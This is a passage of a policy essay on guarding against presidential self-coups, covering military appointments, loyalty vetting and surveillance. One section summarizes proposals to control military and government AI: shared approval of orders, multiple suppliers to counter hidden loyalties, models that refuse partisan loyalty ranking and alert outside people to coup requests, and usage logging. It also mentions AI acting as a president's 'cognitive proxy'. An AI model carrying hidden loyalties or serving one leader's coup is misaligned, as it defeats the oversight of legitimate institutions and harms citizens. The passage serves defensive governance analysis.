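
### Limiting appointments and control of machines

Fujimori gave himself control over the appointment of service commanders five months before he closed Congress. Parliamentary confirmation and fixed terms make it harder for a president to fill the top posts with loyalists. But confirmation does not necessarily limit dismissal. Trump dismissed General CQ Brown, whom the US Senate had confirmed. Stronger limits on dismissal carry a risk, since an elected government that cannot remove a general may lose control of the army.

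Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders to these systems would either pass through several officers in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. Armed forces would also develop the systems with AI from several independent companies, so that hidden loyalties in one company's AI could not affect them all.

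However, sharing control among a few people could make loyalty forecasting more useful. Suppose three officials must approve an order, and each has a 20% chance of refusing an illegal one. A president who knows nothing about them gets all three approvals 51% of the time. If he can fill the posts with people cleared by the 90% accurate method from the earlier examples, the figure rises to 92%. If one of the three is a judge he cannot choose, it falls to 76%. Shared control therefore works better when different institutions appoint the officials.

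Davidson and colleagues also want government AI to follow the law and not serve partisan interests. Such rules could matter well before armies have robot soldiers. Lawfare warns that AI could already act as a "cognitive proxy" that carries a president's policy preferences to every level of government. A rule against partisan use could also cover loyalty screening, so a model would refuse to rank generals by their loyalty to the president.

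Davidson and colleagues recommend writing the rules into contracts and into the instructions that models are trained to follow, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. They also suggest that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. They concede that strict rules could reduce productivity and so give a leader an excuse to remove them.

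Misuse can also be hard to recognize in a single session, so they recommend that AI developers keep logs and review patterns of use. In loyalty screening, for example, a request to summarize one colonel's legal objections looks like ordinary office work, while the same request about 200 colonels looks much more suspicious. But a president whose staff ran a downloaded model on their own computers could avoid the contract and the outside review.

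### Publicizing what surveillance gets wrong

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recommends publicizing the failures of AI surveillance to reduce the fear it creates. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion" showing that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They also suggest treating political blacklists as a red line and challenging surveillance in court. In 2023, for example, the activist Nikolay Glukhin won a case at the European Court of Human Rights after Moscow's subway cameras identified him, although Russia had already left the court's system.

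Publicity might also make a president trust his forecasts less. But a badly informed leader may attempt a self-coup that a better-informed one would avoid. Whether this justifies giving him better information depends on how cautious he is and whether he realizes how little he knows.

Suppose 100 presidents consider a self-coup and 50 of them would succeed if they tried. Cautious presidents attempt one only if they think their chance of success is above 75%, and reckless ones do if they think it is above one in three.

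| What the presidents have | Attempts if cautious | Successes if cautious | Attempts if reckless | Successes if reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast, so they assume even odds | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A worthless forecast that promises everyone an 80% chance | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| A perfect forecast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If presidents learn that their forecast is worthless, the cautious ones make no attempts and the reckless ones make as many as before. If they are given a perfect forecast instead, each group makes 50 fewer failed attempts but just as many successful ones. The objection is therefore right that better information can prevent self-coups, and this matters because failed attempts can still get people killed. But it is a poor reason to help a president assess his officers, since the successful attempts would still happen.

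A president can know that a self-coup would probably fail even if he does not know who would stop it. Bolsonaro held back after his army commander refused to take part. Service chiefs could give the same warning publicly by declaring, well before any crisis, that the armed forces will not act against parliament or the courts. Such statements can backfire, as Brazil's commanders found when protesters read theirs as encouragement. A chief who refused to sign would also show a president looking for accomplices that he might be willing to help.

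The mistakes of a secret loyalty program are hard to publicize. In Turkey, many errors became known only after the government had dismissed people, and publicity did not end the dismissals.

### Finding spies without collecting opinions

Armed forces have good reasons to watch some of their own people. In 2024, South Korea's counterintelligence command investigated a military intelligence employee who had sold details of undercover agents to a suspected Chinese agent. A security expert told Hwang that splitting the command's work could make agencies miss their chance to act while handing cases to one another. According to Segye Ilbo, the opposition says the reform weakens South Korea against the North, while the ruling party says specialization will strengthen it. The new bodies started work only at the end of July 2026, and there is no way to count any spies they have missed.

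The views partly overlap, because the same expert thought ending centralized background checks across the military might be justified. An agency can look for foreign payments or copied files without asking what an officer thinks of the president.

Banning investigators from asking officers anything about politics would go too far, because an officer who belongs to a group planning violence is a danger whatever his politics. Germany's military counterintelligence service, for example, looks for extremists in the ranks. A reasonable rule would let investigators examine officers' conduct and concrete ties to foreign powers or violent groups, but not how they vote, what they think of leaders or which lawful politicians they are friends with.

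One test of a vetting question is whether investigators would still ask it if another party governed. They would still ask whether an officer had taken money from a foreign government, but probably not how close he was to the Democratic Party. The test would allow "Would he carry out an order to close parliament?" because the question favors no party, but a list of the answers would be very useful to a president planning a self-coup. The rules must therefore also forbid investigators from predicting how officers would respond to such orders, and keep vetting files away from the president's staff.

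South Korea's reform shows how hard it is to vet people on conduct alone. Lee Jong-yoon reports that the ministry promised to exclude anyone involved in the 2024 martial law from the new bodies and to select only politically neutral staff. Investigators can establish involvement from what people did, but they may have to ask about opinions to judge neutrality.

AI could make vetting easier to check in one respect. Auditors can read a program's instructions if the agency has to keep every version, whereas an informer's instructions may exist only in his memory. Auditors could also test the program with pairs of invented personnel files that are identical except for a remark about the president. If the remark repeatedly changes the risk score, the program is judging politics. The test does not require collecting real officers' opinions, but it would miss a second program that the agency kept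 hidden.

The auditors also need to be independent of the people they check. South Korea's compliance committee answers to the defense minister. A military official also complained to Hwang that the January proposal would still put all the redistributed powers under one official below the minister. Regular reports to parliament are a stronger check if opposition members can see the underlying records.

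Courts can help, but they work slowly. In 2017 the command's predecessor spied on presidential campaigns, including Moon Jae-in's, and on retired generals who were expected to join them. The Center for Military Human Rights Korea's *Court Victory over Files on Spying on Opposition Politicians* (2021) describes how the group requested the surveillance reports in 2019 and partly won its case in June 2021. By then, Moon was in the last year of his presidency.
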